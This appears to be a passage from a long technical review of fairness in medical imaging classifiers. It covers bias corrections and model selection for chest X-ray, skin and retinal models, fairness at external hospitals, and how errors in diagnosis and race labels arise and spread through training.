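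*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* favours max-min fairness for clinical use. A developer with a max-min classifier can always equalise the groups later by reducing performance for the better-off ones, but turning an equalised classifier into a max-min one is much harder. Max-min fairness also avoids the conflict between calibration and equalized odds, because it requires only a choice of error measure. Enforcing equalized odds changes the level of risk at which the classifier flags patients in some groups, which can move decisions away from the thresholds that clinical guidelines recommend.

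Zong and colleagues argue that the right standard depends on the task. When patients compete for a limited number of intensive-care beds, one group's gain is another's loss, so differences between groups matter in themselves. In diagnosis, a missed tumour in group A doesn't help anyone in group B, and deliberately worsening A's results conflicts with the medical duty to do no harm. Chest X-ray triage involves both diagnosis and competition, because flagging a patient is a diagnostic judgement that also moves that patient ahead of others in the radiologist's queue.

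Max-min fairness can favor a model that widens the gap between groups. Zong and colleagues found that SWAD could do this while improving results for every group, and they left open whether such a model is fairer. For a diagnostic task, patients in the worse-off group seem to have little reason to prefer the old model, but the wider gap would still be a good reason to look for its cause.

Two other standards limit how much performance a correction may sacrifice. *OxEnsemble* (2025) recommends setting a minimum level of performance that the classifier must reach in every group. Tan and colleagues require that no group have a higher average error than it had under ordinary training. If model 1 is the ordinary model, model 2 fails this test because accuracy in group A falls by 3 points. They class such a result as fairness by compromise and would accept it only if no model improved both groups.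 This standard also depends on the baseline, since a correction can easily avoid raising any group's error if the ordinary model was badly trained.

### Which trained model to keep

Every method produces many candidate models, because developers try different settings and can stop training at different points. The usual rule is to keep the model with the best overall result, which would be model 1 in the example. Zong and colleagues compared this rule with two others, using only models from ordinary training. The first discards any model if another does better in at least one group and no worse in the others, then picks the remaining model with the best worst-group AUROC. The second picks the model closest to a hypothetical one that has the best result seen in each group, which in the example is 90% in A and 83% in B. Model 2 is 3 points away from it, compared with 5 for model 1 and 9.2 for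 model 3, so the second rule selects model 2. The first rule also selects model 2.

On the medical datasets, choosing models by worst-group AUROC gave an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 for worst-group performance, compared with 2.5 for the usual rule (lower is better). The difference was significant, and there was no significant loss in overall AUROC. None of the purpose-built corrections achieved this. Changing the selection rule takes almost no extra work if the validation images have demographic labels.

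Whether a correction appears to work can also depend on how researchers select models. In the 2022 chest X-ray comparison, the adversary and the matching penalties hardly narrowed the gaps when the researchers selected models by worst-group AUROC, because the selected models had a very small λ. The gaps closed only in models with a large λ, which the researchers had rejected under this rule.

### Smaller gaps on familiar data

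The most favourable large test is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), by researchers at MIT and Emory University, two of whom also worked on the 2022 comparison. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering six methods, four findings and four ways of grouping patients, with 12 settings and three random starting points for each combination. The methods were ordinary training, balanced resampling, GroupDRO, adversarial debiasing with and without conditioning on the diagnosis, and a general technique that averages a network's parameters during training. The researchers measured the gap between groups in the share of sick patients a model missed.

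With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. For an enlarged heart, the gap was 20 points, and GroupDRO and adversarial debiasing closed it while keeping AUROC about the same. Results were similar for other findings and groupings, and when measured by the worst group's AUROC instead of the overall AUROC. On 6,800 retinal images, ordinary training left a gap of 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, and some corrections could reduce it with little loss of AUROC. On skin images, the gaps were under 2 points before any correction.

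These results seem to contradict the 2022 finding that parity makes everyone worse off, partly because the two studies measured parity differently. The 2022 comparison looked for parity in both TPR and FPR, while the 2024 one required it in only one error rate, between two groups, at one threshold. A correction can meet this easier requirement just by shifting one group's scores.

Shifting scores has drawbacks that AUROC doesn't measure. For "no finding", models with smaller gaps between groups in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration error, with correlations ranging from −0.45 for combinations of sex and race to −0.85 for age. Fairer models also had lower F1 scores and average precision, which measures how often positive calls are correct across all thresholds. If most of the benefit comes from shifting scores, setting a separate threshold for each group could achieve it without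 retraining.

### At other hospitals

The 2024 researchers then tested the same models on five collections from elsewhere, including one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally also had one on the new images, but fairness carried over less consistently. In 5 of the 16 pairings of a medical finding with a demographic grouping, models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another 3, the correlation between the gaps was positive but weak. Correlations ranged from 0.98 for pleural effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and groups defined by both sex and race.

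A gap can appear at a new hospital even if performance falls for everyone, as long as it falls further for one group:

gap at new hospital = gap at old hospital + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One ordinary model was trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding". On CheXpert images, it missed disease about equally often in women and men, with an insignificant difference of 0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. This gap didn't exist in the CheXpert data, so no correction applied to that data could have revealed it.

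The researchers also looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair on images from other datasets, using only the original hospital's data. Across 42 combinations of external dataset, finding and grouping, models whose features revealed the least about the patient's group had smaller gaps on the new images than the model with the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR. Among the six methods, adversarial debiasing without conditioning on the diagnosis gave the smallest average gap.

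This is the best result for adversarial debiasing on clinical images. It is compatible with the 2024 argument by Jones and colleagues that removing demographic information cannot be both effective and harmless, because that argument applies only when training and test data have the same distribution. The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers report values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which 42 settings cannot produce. The values must come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of those settings, and more resamples would have made them even smaller. Only one of the external collections, CheXpert, recorded race, so the evidence on racial gaps comes from a single transfer between two American hospitals.

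Zong and colleagues found no such advantage when they moved models between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR and between two collections of brain scans. No method significantly beat ordinary training, and some that had ranked above it on images from the training source ranked below it on the new images. But they judged methods by AUROC, while the 2024 researchers compared error rates at a threshold, so both results could be right.

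A developer's own fairness test is therefore a poor guide to how fair a model will be elsewhere. The researchers noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of clinical AI models. They recommended that hospitals keep monitoring results for each group after adopting a model.

### When one gap narrows and another widens

A correction can succeed on one measure and fail on another in the same test. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained networks to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays. They set aside 1,000 images for testing, with 250 patients of each sex who had pneumonia and 250 who did not. The corrected version combined balanced sampling with adversarial debiasing. For both the corrected and uncorrected versions, they averaged the scores of five networks and used one threshold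 for men and women.

| | Men, before | Women, before | Men, after | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia cases found (of 250) | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| False alarms (of 250) | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

The gap in AUROC shrank from 0.045 to 0.026, and the difference in false alarms fell from 18 to 6. But the corrected classifier found ten more cases in men and only one more in women, so the gap in TPR grew from 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points. The difference in false alarms shrank partly because results got worse for men, who had 8 more false alarms, while women had 4 fewer.

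Whether the correction made the classifier fairer depends on whether a missed pneumonia is worse than a false alarm. For a triage tool it usually is, so the gap in true positive rate (TPR) matters most, and the correction widened it. But the changes are small, and the 95% interval for the final TPR gap runs from −0.6 to 12.2 points, so the widening could be due to chance. Adversarial debiasing alone reduced the AUROC gap to 0.003, while the combination had the highest overall AUROC, at 0.864.

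*The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy* (Rocha and Krohling, 2026) tested corrections at three stages of a skin-cancer classifier. A network first scored photographs of skin lesions, and a second, smaller classifier combined these scores with clinical information about the patient. The corrections, applied only to the second classifier, were a resampling method similar to reweighing, an adversarial method, and an adjustment of the finished predictions. The table gives results for a small neural network on one of three datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, that of sick patients classified correctly and that of healthy patients classified correctly.

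| Correction | Balanced accuracy | Positive predictions, gap between sexes (points) | TPR gap between sexes (points) | TPR gap between skin types (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 9.5 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Resampling | 84.1% | 10.3 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 11.1 | 9.6 | 19.7 |
| Adjusted predictions | 81.8% | 0.2 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| All three | 80.8% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Resampling and the adversary made no useful difference, while adjusting the predictions more than halved the TPR gaps and lowered balanced accuracy by about 2 points. Adding the other two corrections lowered accuracy further without narrowing those gaps. The comparison may underrate the adversary, because Rocha and Krohling tuned its weight for all three methods combined and then used the same weight to test it alone. That weight was only 0.003 on this dataset. The near-zero gap in positive predictions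 is also of doubtful value if skin cancer is more common in one sex.

### Rare findings and the price of a lower threshold

Chest X-ray collections are long-tailed, meaning a few findings are common and many are rare. A rare finding in a small demographic group may have only a handful of examples. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, compared ways of detecting such cases on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, and on MIMIC-CXR. One method gave extra weight to each rare combination of finding and group. They then kept the resulting model's scores unchanged and set new thresholds for the rare findings. Each new threshold maximised the TPR in the worst-off group, provided that at least 5% or 10% of the alerts on validation images were correct.

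| | Rare findings missed, VinDr-CXR | Alerts per 100 studies | Rare findings missed, MIMIC-CXR | Alerts per 100 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% | – | 85.9% | – |
| GroupDRO | 54.0% | – | 88.8% | – |
| Weights by finding and group | 47.1% | 4.9 | 86.6% | 6.4 |
| Same scores, 10% of alerts correct | 31.3% | 18.2 | 81.1% | 7.1 |
| Same scores, 5% of alerts correct | 26.9% | 38.9 | 74.1% | 19.3 |

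On MIMIC-CXR, neither GroupDRO nor the weights reduced the number of missed findings, but lower thresholds did. In the worst-off racial group, they cut the share of missed findings from 94.5% to 88.0%. How dangerous the same model looks therefore depends heavily on the threshold, which many fairness papers mention only in passing.

The extra alerts are a serious drawback. The VinDr-CXR test set has only 56 rare findings in 1,500 studies, or 3.7 per 100, so at least nine in ten of the 38.9 alerts per 100 studies must be false. Pham and colleagues regard the choice of threshold as a clinical policy and don't recommend either setting. With so few rare findings, the results for individual groups are also uncertain. With the lowest thresholds, the classifier missed 15.7% of rare findings in the worse-off sex but 26.9% overall. The overall figure can be higher because it includes images without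 a usable record of the patient's sex, and only 49% of the test images have one.

### New models, new data and help from clinicians

Classifiers built on better pretrained networks still show gaps between demographic groups. Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of building a classifier for eight findings on top of Rad-DINO, whose parameters they left unchanged. The most elaborate version, which combined features from several layers, had the highest AUROC for every finding, but its effect on gaps varied. It reduced the differences between racial groups for lung lesions but increased them for pneumonia, even though the AUROC for pneumonia rose from 0.791 with the simplest version to 0.855.

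Some researchers have recently reported success by changing more than the loss function. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) train a separate classifier for each demographic group and add a network that determines, for each image, how much to rely on each classifier and whether to ask a clinician. The system needs demographic labels only during training. On several medical datasets, it gave a better balance of accuracy, equality between groups and clinicians' workload than methods that handle fairness and human help separately. The result isn't directly comparable with the other benchmarks, because the system can draw on a clinician's opinion as well as the image.

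Others work on the training data. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* reports gains in both from synthetic images. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* uses a small sample to decide which real images to collect. It starts with 512 Black and 512 white patients and estimates how hard each finding is to learn in each group. The estimates indicate whether to add equal numbers from both groups or concentrate on one, up to a total of 30,000 images. The paper reports that this can reduce racial differences in performance. The large benchmarks all used fixed datasets, so none of them tested the option of obtaining more images.

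### What the test labels leave uncertain

Most of these comparisons have a weakness that better statistics cannot fix. In MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the same software labeled both the training and test images from their radiology reports, so a classifier scores higher when it repeats the software's errors. When the 2022 researchers had a radiologist check a sample, many of the "no finding" labels were wrong, most often for the oldest patients.

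Exceptions include VinDr-CXR, whose images were annotated by radiologists, and the collection that Haupt and colleagues used, in which experts marked the pneumonia cases. But even when a classifier is tested at another hospital, a gap that appears there can come from the classifier, the patients or the labels, because the new hospital may also label its images differently.

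## Where wrong labels come from in medical imaging data

A patient's disease can become an outcome label only after a doctor orders a scan and a radiologist reads it and writes a report. In most large X-ray collections, software then converts the report into binary labels. Errors can enter at every step, and checking only the last step will miss errors made earlier.

### From the patient to the report

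People who never get a scan are missing from the dataset. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* cites a study of American emergency departments in which Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive diagnostic imaging, even after adjustment for many other differences. This can mean that one group's images show more advanced disease, though it doesn't make any label wrong.

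A radiologist may miss a disease or see something that isn't there. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and say whether they agreed with the recorded label. The two gave different answers for 24 of the MIMIC-CXR images and 23 of the CheXpert images, about one in five. In 40 of these 47 cases, one radiologist accepted the recorded disease while the other saw no finding or couldn't make the disease out. Rafferty and Rajan attribute this to image quality. Public collections often contain smaller versions of the hospital's images, and shrinking an image can hide small abnormalities.

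Doctors' errors can also differ between groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite evidence that doctors underdiagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, more often in Black patients than in non-Hispanic white patients. Radiologists' reports usually begin with the reason for the scan and some of the patient's history, so a referring doctor who takes one group's symptoms less seriously can influence what the radiologist looks for. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) points out that radiologists cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray and concludes that any racial bias in a model more likely comes from the data or the algorithm, but the data include these reports.

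### From the report to the label

The best-known labelling software is the CheXpert labeller. Its developers used it on CheXpert, and it also supplied the labels for MIMIC-CXR. ChestX-ray14 got its labels from an older program, NegBio, according to *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*. The CheXpert labeller follows fixed rules, which *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes:

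1. The software searches the report's "Impression" section, the radiologist's closing summary, for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled.
2. It uses the grammar of the sentence to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. If no rule settles the matter, the mention counts as positive.
3. It combines the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations, and leaves the label blank if the report doesn't mention the observation.

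Each step can go wrong. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" but has a positive label for pneumonia. The software probably failed to connect "no" with "pneumonia", so the second step applied its default label, which is positive. Blank labels cause the opposite error, because developers commonly treat them as negative, even though the radiologist may have seen an old or minor abnormality and not thought it worth mentioning. Developers also have to choose how to treat uncertain labels. The 2022 comparison of chest X-ray corrections counted them as negative for fracture and pneumothorax, so a patient with a suspected collapsed lung was labeled as not having one. One report usually covers several images, and all of them get the same labels even if the disease is visible in only one.

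The "no finding" label is especially prone to error because it depends on all the others. If the software misses even one disease, or the disease isn't on its list, a sick patient can be labeled "no finding". In *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, two radiologists reviewed 1,000 reports that similar software had labeled. The software identified 99% of the reports that should have been labeled "no finding", but 30% of the "no finding" labels it assigned were wrong.

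Rafferty and Rajan's radiologists looked at the images themselves, 20 for each of six labels in each dataset. The table gives the percentage of labels that each radiologist accepted.

| Recorded label | MIMIC-CXR, first and second radiologist | CheXpert, first and second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85%, 80% | 85%, 75% |
| Enlarged heart | 80%, 95% | 50%, 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55%, 70% | 70%, 65% |
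| Pneumonia | 45%, 40% | 35%, 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30%, 40% | 20%, 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15%, 30% | 30%, 40% |

Overall, the radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR and about half of those in CheXpert. These percentages count rare and common labels equally, and each is based on only 20 images, so they are not error rates for the whole datasets. At least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of these cases. Most of the disputed labels therefore seem to be the software's mistakes, though disagreement between radiologists also contributed. Rafferty and Rajan did not compare labels between demographic groups.

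### The audit of 1,200 reports

The 2022 researchers selected 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the CheXpert labeller had marked "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (white, Black or other). A radiologist on the team read each report, without seeing the X-ray or any other information about the patient, and judged whether it described no finding. The radiologist agreed with the labeller in 64.1% of cases.

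Label accuracy did not differ significantly by sex, ethnicity or combinations of the two. It did differ by age, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80. The researchers suggest that older patients often have several conditions at once, which makes their reports harder for both software and radiologists to label.

The audit measured the share of "no finding" labels that were right. That share falls when disease is more common, even if the software is equally good in both age groups, so the age difference doesn't prove that the software reads older patients' reports less well. As an invented example, suppose the software gives the label to 95% of reports without disease and, wrongly, to 20% of reports with disease.

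| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reports without disease | 600 | 200 |
| Correct "no finding" labels | 570 | 190 |
| Wrong "no finding" labels | 80 | 160 |
| Share of "no finding" labels that are correct | 88% | 54% |

The real difference in disease rates between age groups is also large. In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 are labeled "no finding", compared with 23% from patients over 80.

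The audit also covered only reports marked "no finding", so it could not detect healthy patients whom the software had marked as sick. With about 600 reports for each sex, it could easily have missed a difference of up to 5 percentage points. Most importantly, the radiologist checked the software's labels against the reports, not the patients' actual condition. If the original radiologists missed disease more often in Black patients, the software would label the missed cases "no finding", matching the reports, and the audit would count those labels as correct.

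The researchers also compared an ordinary classifier's scores with deaths in hospital and length of stay, which don't depend on how radiologists word their reports. Among patients with the same "no finding" score, those whose ethnicity was recorded as "other" died more often and stayed longer. The labels may understate how ill these patients are, but the differences could also reflect illnesses that a chest X-ray doesn't show, or differences in care, so they are only weak evidence of label error.

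### Newer labelling software

Large language models now do some of this labelling. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared GPT-4 and three other tools, including the CheXpert labeller, with three radiologists who read the same reports. It used 3,665 reports from Indiana University and 692 from MIMIC, and the MIMIC set was balanced by age, sex, and race and ethnicity. On the MIMIC reports, the CheXpert labeller got 90.2% of labels right and GPT-4 got 91.6%. These figures are much higher than the 64.1% in the 2022 audit because they cover 14 labels per report, most of which are easy negatives, while the audit covered only the error-prone "no finding" label.

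Error rates again differed by age. For the three other tools, they were highest in patients over 80, at 15.8% on average. GPT-4's highest rate was 8.3%, in patients aged 60 to 80. The researchers had fewer labels to score for GPT-4 (7,336 on the MIMIC reports, compared with 9,688 for the CheXpert labeller), so the comparison isn't exact.

Better labels may also shrink classifiers' gaps between demographic groups. Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, trained "no finding" classifiers on 243,331 MIMIC-CXR images, first with labels from the CheXpert labeller and then with labels that a language model extracted from the same reports. With the language model's labels, the difference in false positive rates between Black and white patients fell from 0.071 to 0.054 in an ordinary network, and gaps between age groups fell by 35%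 to 46% across all the models.

Khosravi and colleagues think the language model's labels contain fewer errors, which is plausible, but they do not report having radiologists check the new labels for each demographic group. If the new labels also replaced the old ones in the test set, part of the improvement could come from measuring the gap differently rather than from a fairer classifier. A language model also cannot recover findings that the radiologist missed or left out of the report.

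Checks by demographic group remain rare for this newer software. Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, compared commercial and open-source tools on children's reports because few independent tests of this kind existed. Evidence from outside medical imaging suggests that model size matters. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* used language models to extract symptoms from clinical notes. The large model had a precision of 0.95 for both men and women and was consistent across racial groups. A much smaller model had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Some of these groups contained very few patients.

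### The dispute over the 2021 study

The dispute over what the 2021 underdiagnosis study showed centres on wrong labels. Because the groups with the most missed disease also had the fewest false alarms, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues ruled out random errors as the only cause. They acknowledged that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain the same bias, and that nobody had tested the labelling software in separate groups. They thought this made the result more worrying, because a classifier trained on records of biased care could amplify the bias.

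Bernhardt and colleagues replied that the study's design could not support a conclusion about the classifiers. Groups in a dataset can differ in who the patients are (population shift), in how common a disease is (prevalence shift), or in how doctors or software label the same appearance (annotation shift).

Under population or prevalence shift, a given appearance means the same thing in every group. The classifier's true and false positive rates rise or fall together, and developers can respond with resampling, reweighting or new thresholds. Under annotation shift, the same shadow on the lung is labeled as disease in one group and as "no finding" in another. Bernhardt and colleagues think relabeling the images is the most effective remedy for this, and perhaps the only one. They argue that measuring only the gap between groups doesn't show which remedy is appropriate.

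Their second argument is that any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels, because the 2021 researchers split each dataset at random. Suppose doctors recorded 30 of 100 sick patients in one group as healthy. A perfect classifier would flag all 100, and the test would count 30 of them as false alarms. A classifier that had learned to make exactly the doctors' mistakes would appear to make no errors. Treating the measured gap as real underdiagnosis assumes that the test labels are largely correct. But then the training labels are largely correct too, and the classifier can't have learned its bias from them.

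This argument is a convincing criticism of the design, but the perfect classifier in its example doesn't fit the 2021 results. That classifier would produce extra false alarms in the underdiagnosed group, whereas Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer. A difference in disease rates combined with a shared threshold fits the results better, and the later finding that racial groups have similar AUROCs but different error rates supports this explanation. The classifiers may also have partly learned doctors' underdiagnosis, as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues feared.

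In the 1,200-report audit, the software's "no finding" labels were least reliable for patients over 80, which should make a classifier more likely to miss disease in old patients. But in MIMIC-CXR, the classifiers missed disease most often in young patients, so the software's errors probably don't explain the age gap. Gaps by race and sex are harder to explain because the audit could not detect underdiagnosis by doctors.

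Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, in the same journal, *Nature Medicine*, which also printed a reply to both. The two sides disagree less than the dispute suggests, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves written that the disparities probably originate in the data. But to show that a classifier amplifies bias, researchers would need to know how much bias the labels already contained, and measuring that would require a diagnosis that doesn't come from the same reports.

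### Errors in the demographic label

Researchers usually take a patient's race from hospital records and treat it as fact. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) compared the race and ethnicity recorded for 4,333 children in three Michigan health systems with what their parents reported. A record counted as an exact match only if it listed the same categories the parent reported, including every category for a child of mixed race. Between 41% and 78% of records met that standard, depending on the health system. The table shows the results after the researchers merged the categories into five or six broad ones.

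| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial categories on offer | 17 | 6 | 49 |
| Records that match the parents' answer | 88% | 79% | 82% |
| Black children whose record says Black | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| Hispanic children whose record says Hispanic | 81% | 79% | 33% |
| Records with no race | 2% | 10% | 8% |

The records missed many Black children but rarely labeled other children as Black. At least 97% of the children recorded as Black were also Black according to their parents, but in system B, 77 of the 265 Black children were not recorded as Black. Only 16 of these were entered as white, while 38 were under "other" and 22 had no race on record. A researcher who drops the last two categories, as many do, would therefore exclude 60 Black children, far more than the 16 mislabeled as white.

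Studies of other patients found similar problems, though the rates vary:

- *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a study in which records identified 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients correctly, and rarely put anyone else in those groups.
- *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found that the recorded race disagreed with the patient's own answer for 13% of 117 patients, and the recorded ethnicity for 6%.
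- *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* found errors for 56 of 206 children in an emergency department, including all 15 non-Hispanic children of more than one race.
- In *Discrepancies in Race and Ethnicity Documentation*, 48.2% of participants described themselves as white, but only 33.2% were white according to their records. More than half of the participants were born outside the United States.

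One cause of wrong race labels is that staff feel awkward asking about race and enter their own guess. Another is the form used to record it. System A offered a Middle Eastern category, and 51 parents chose it, but the records listed 33 of their children as white and only 8 as Middle Eastern. System B had no such category. Self-report isn't a perfect standard, because race is a social category and a child's two parents may answer differently.

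Error rates from one hospital may not apply to another. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* found wide differences between hospitals in Florida and warns against judging a hospital's records by the state's average. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert each come from a single institution, so the Michigan figures show only what kinds of errors to expect in them, not how often they occur.

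Even a correct entry can be too broad to be useful. The 2022 comparison divided patients into white, Black and other, which put 24% of MIMIC-CXR images and 38% of CheXpert images into "other". A classifier could do well for one group in that category and badly for another, and the results wouldn't show it. Many datasets don't record race at all. *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias* (2025), an article from the Radiological Society of North America, mentions a review of 23 public chest X-ray datasets, only 17% of which reported race or ethnicity.

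Skin datasets often record skin type instead of race, usually on the Fitzpatrick scale, which defines six types by how easily skin burns and tans. Annotators who have only a photograph must judge by colour instead, which also depends on the lighting, the camera and any redness from the disease. Two annotators can easily assign neighbouring types to the same photograph. If a developer then merges the six types into "lighter" and "darker", some of these small disagreements become disagreements about which group the patient belongs to.

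When the demographic label is missing, a developer can train a model to infer it from the image. *From Detection to Mitigation* reports AUROCs of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race when inferring them from the features of a chest X-ray network. AUROC differs from accuracy, and a high AUROC can still leave many labels wrong. If the scores of two groups form bell curves of equal width, a threshold with equal error rates in both groups misclassifies about 30% of patients at an AUROC of 0.77, 15% at 0.93 and 7% at 0.98.

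### Random, group-dependent and image-dependent errors

Which patients have wrong labels matters more for a correction than how many labels are wrong. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) distinguishes errors spread throughout a dataset from errors concentrated in one subgroup, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to concentrated errors as a fairness problem. The chance of an error can also depend on what the image shows.

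Errors are random if every patient with the same true condition has the same chance of a wrong label:

P(wrong label | condition, group, image) = P(wrong label | condition)

The rate of wrong labels may differ between sick and healthy patients. For example, software may overlook the "no" in a sentence about pneumonia equally often in every group and for every kind of image, and so label some patients without pneumonia as having it.

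With group-dependent errors, the chance also depends on the patient's group:

P(wrong label | condition, group, image) = P(wrong label | condition, group)

Label errors can be more common in one demographic group than in another. This happens with diagnosis labels if doctors overlook chronic lung disease more often in Black patients than in white patients whose lungs look the same. It happens with demographic labels when hospital staff record Black children as "other" more often than they do white children.

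When label errors are image-dependent, the chance of a wrong label varies with the image, even among patients who share a condition and a group. A radiologist is more likely to miss a little fluid around one lung (a small one-sided effusion) than a large amount around both. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) found that report-writing models detected small one-sided effusions less often, and the pattern held with a second model, a second dataset and different labelling software. The paper suggests that the models may have learned this from errors in the training data, but small effusions are also harder to see. Demographic labels inferred by a model have image-dependent errors too, because the model fails on patients whose images look unusual for their group.

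Image-dependent errors can look like group-dependent ones. Suppose radiologists miss 30% of small effusions and 5% of large ones, whoever the patient is. If 20% of the effusions in group A are small, compared with 60% in group B, the radiologists will miss 10% of all effusions in A and 20% in B. Auditors who counted errors by group would find twice the rate in B, even though the radiologists read the same image the same way for either group. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the auditors would have to compare patients whose disease is equally visible. That requires a second reading of the images, because estimating error rates from the recorded labels alone takes further assumptions.

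## How wrong diagnoses pass through training and reweighting

A network trained on records that miss disease in one group will learn to miss some of that disease too. The errors can stay within that group or affect every group, depending on how well the network can distinguish the groups. Reweighting can reduce these errors or make them worse.

### Errors that stay in one group and errors that spread

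Suppose doctors record a share e of the sick patients in group B as healthy but make no errors in group A. They miss patients at random, so the missed cases look like the recorded ones. For an image x that clearly shows disease, the probability of a disease label is then 1 in group A and 1 − e in group B. As Jones and colleagues explained in their 2023 study of subgroup separability, the network weights each group's rule by the probability, given the image, that the patient belongs to that group. It therefore learns the score

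1 × p(A | x) + (1 − e) × p(B | x) = 1 − e × p(B | x)

If the image reveals the patient's group, p(B | x) is 1 for patients in B and 0 for patients in A, so only scores in B fall. If the image contains no information about the group, p(B | x) is B's share of such patients, and everyone's score falls slightly. For example, suppose e is 25% and B supplies 20% of the sick patients. A network that can tell the groups apart gives clearly sick patients a score of 0.75 in B and 1 in A, while one that can't gives them all 0.95. The average score is the same, but comparing the two groups would not reveal the second network's error.

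In principle, hiding the group from the network should spread the damage this way, but adversarial training helped little against such errors in a later experiment.

The effect on decisions depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.75 still counts as disease, so the network catches the clearest cases in B. It can miss patients with less obvious disease. A patient who would have scored 0.6 with correct labels scores 0.45 and is missed if the network can tell the groups apart, but scores 0.57 and is caught if it can't. If doctors had missed more than half of B's sick patients, a network that could tell the groups apart would miss even the clearest cases in B.

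The size of group B matters most when the groups are hard to tell apart, because it then determines how much the errors are diluted. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* studies the two factors together in mammograms.

### A test on eleven combinations

Jones and colleagues tested the prediction on the eleven combinations of dataset and demographic attribute for which they had measured separability. In each training set they picked one group (women, patients aged 60 or over, non-white patients or patients with darker skin) and relabeled a random 25% of its positive patients as negative. For each combination they trained ten classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all twenty on unaltered labels.

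In the five combinations with separability below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly in either group. As separability rose, accuracy fell further in the group with the altered labels, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy also fell significantly for men, whose labels were intact. Jones and colleagues think the network learned separate rules for men and women, so it had fewer useful examples for each.

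The results fit the theory, but the rate of disease could explain much of the pattern. Between 10% and 30% of the affected group had disease in the five skin and retinal comparisons, compared with 63% to 94% in the six chest X-ray comparisons. If a classifier missed an additional quarter of all sick patients in the affected group, its accuracy for that group would fall by 3 to 8 percentage points on the skin and retinal images but by 16 to 24 points on the X-rays. The higher disease rate also meant that the X-ray datasets contained more wrong labels. Since all the X-ray comparisons had high separability and all the others had lower separability, the experiment can't fully distinguish the effect of separability from that of disease rate. Comparing TPRs would have been more informative than comparing accuracy.

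A second result supports the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers froze all but the last layer of each trained network and retrained that layer to predict the patient's group. In networks trained on the altered labels, the group was easier to predict where the images contained more information about it. This relationship was not significant in networks trained on the original labels. Training on the wrong labels had apparently led the networks to use group membership.

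### What reweighting does to missed diagnoses

In the 1,000-patient example, group A has 800 patients, 400 of them labeled positive, and group B has 200, 40 of them labeled positive. Suppose 80 patients in B are actually sick, but doctors recorded 40 of them as negative. The table shows the effect of each weighting scheme, assuming that the missed cases look like the other sick patients, that disease is clearly visible, and that training stops before the network memorizes individual labels.

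| | No weights | Balancing by group size | Reweighing | Balancing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
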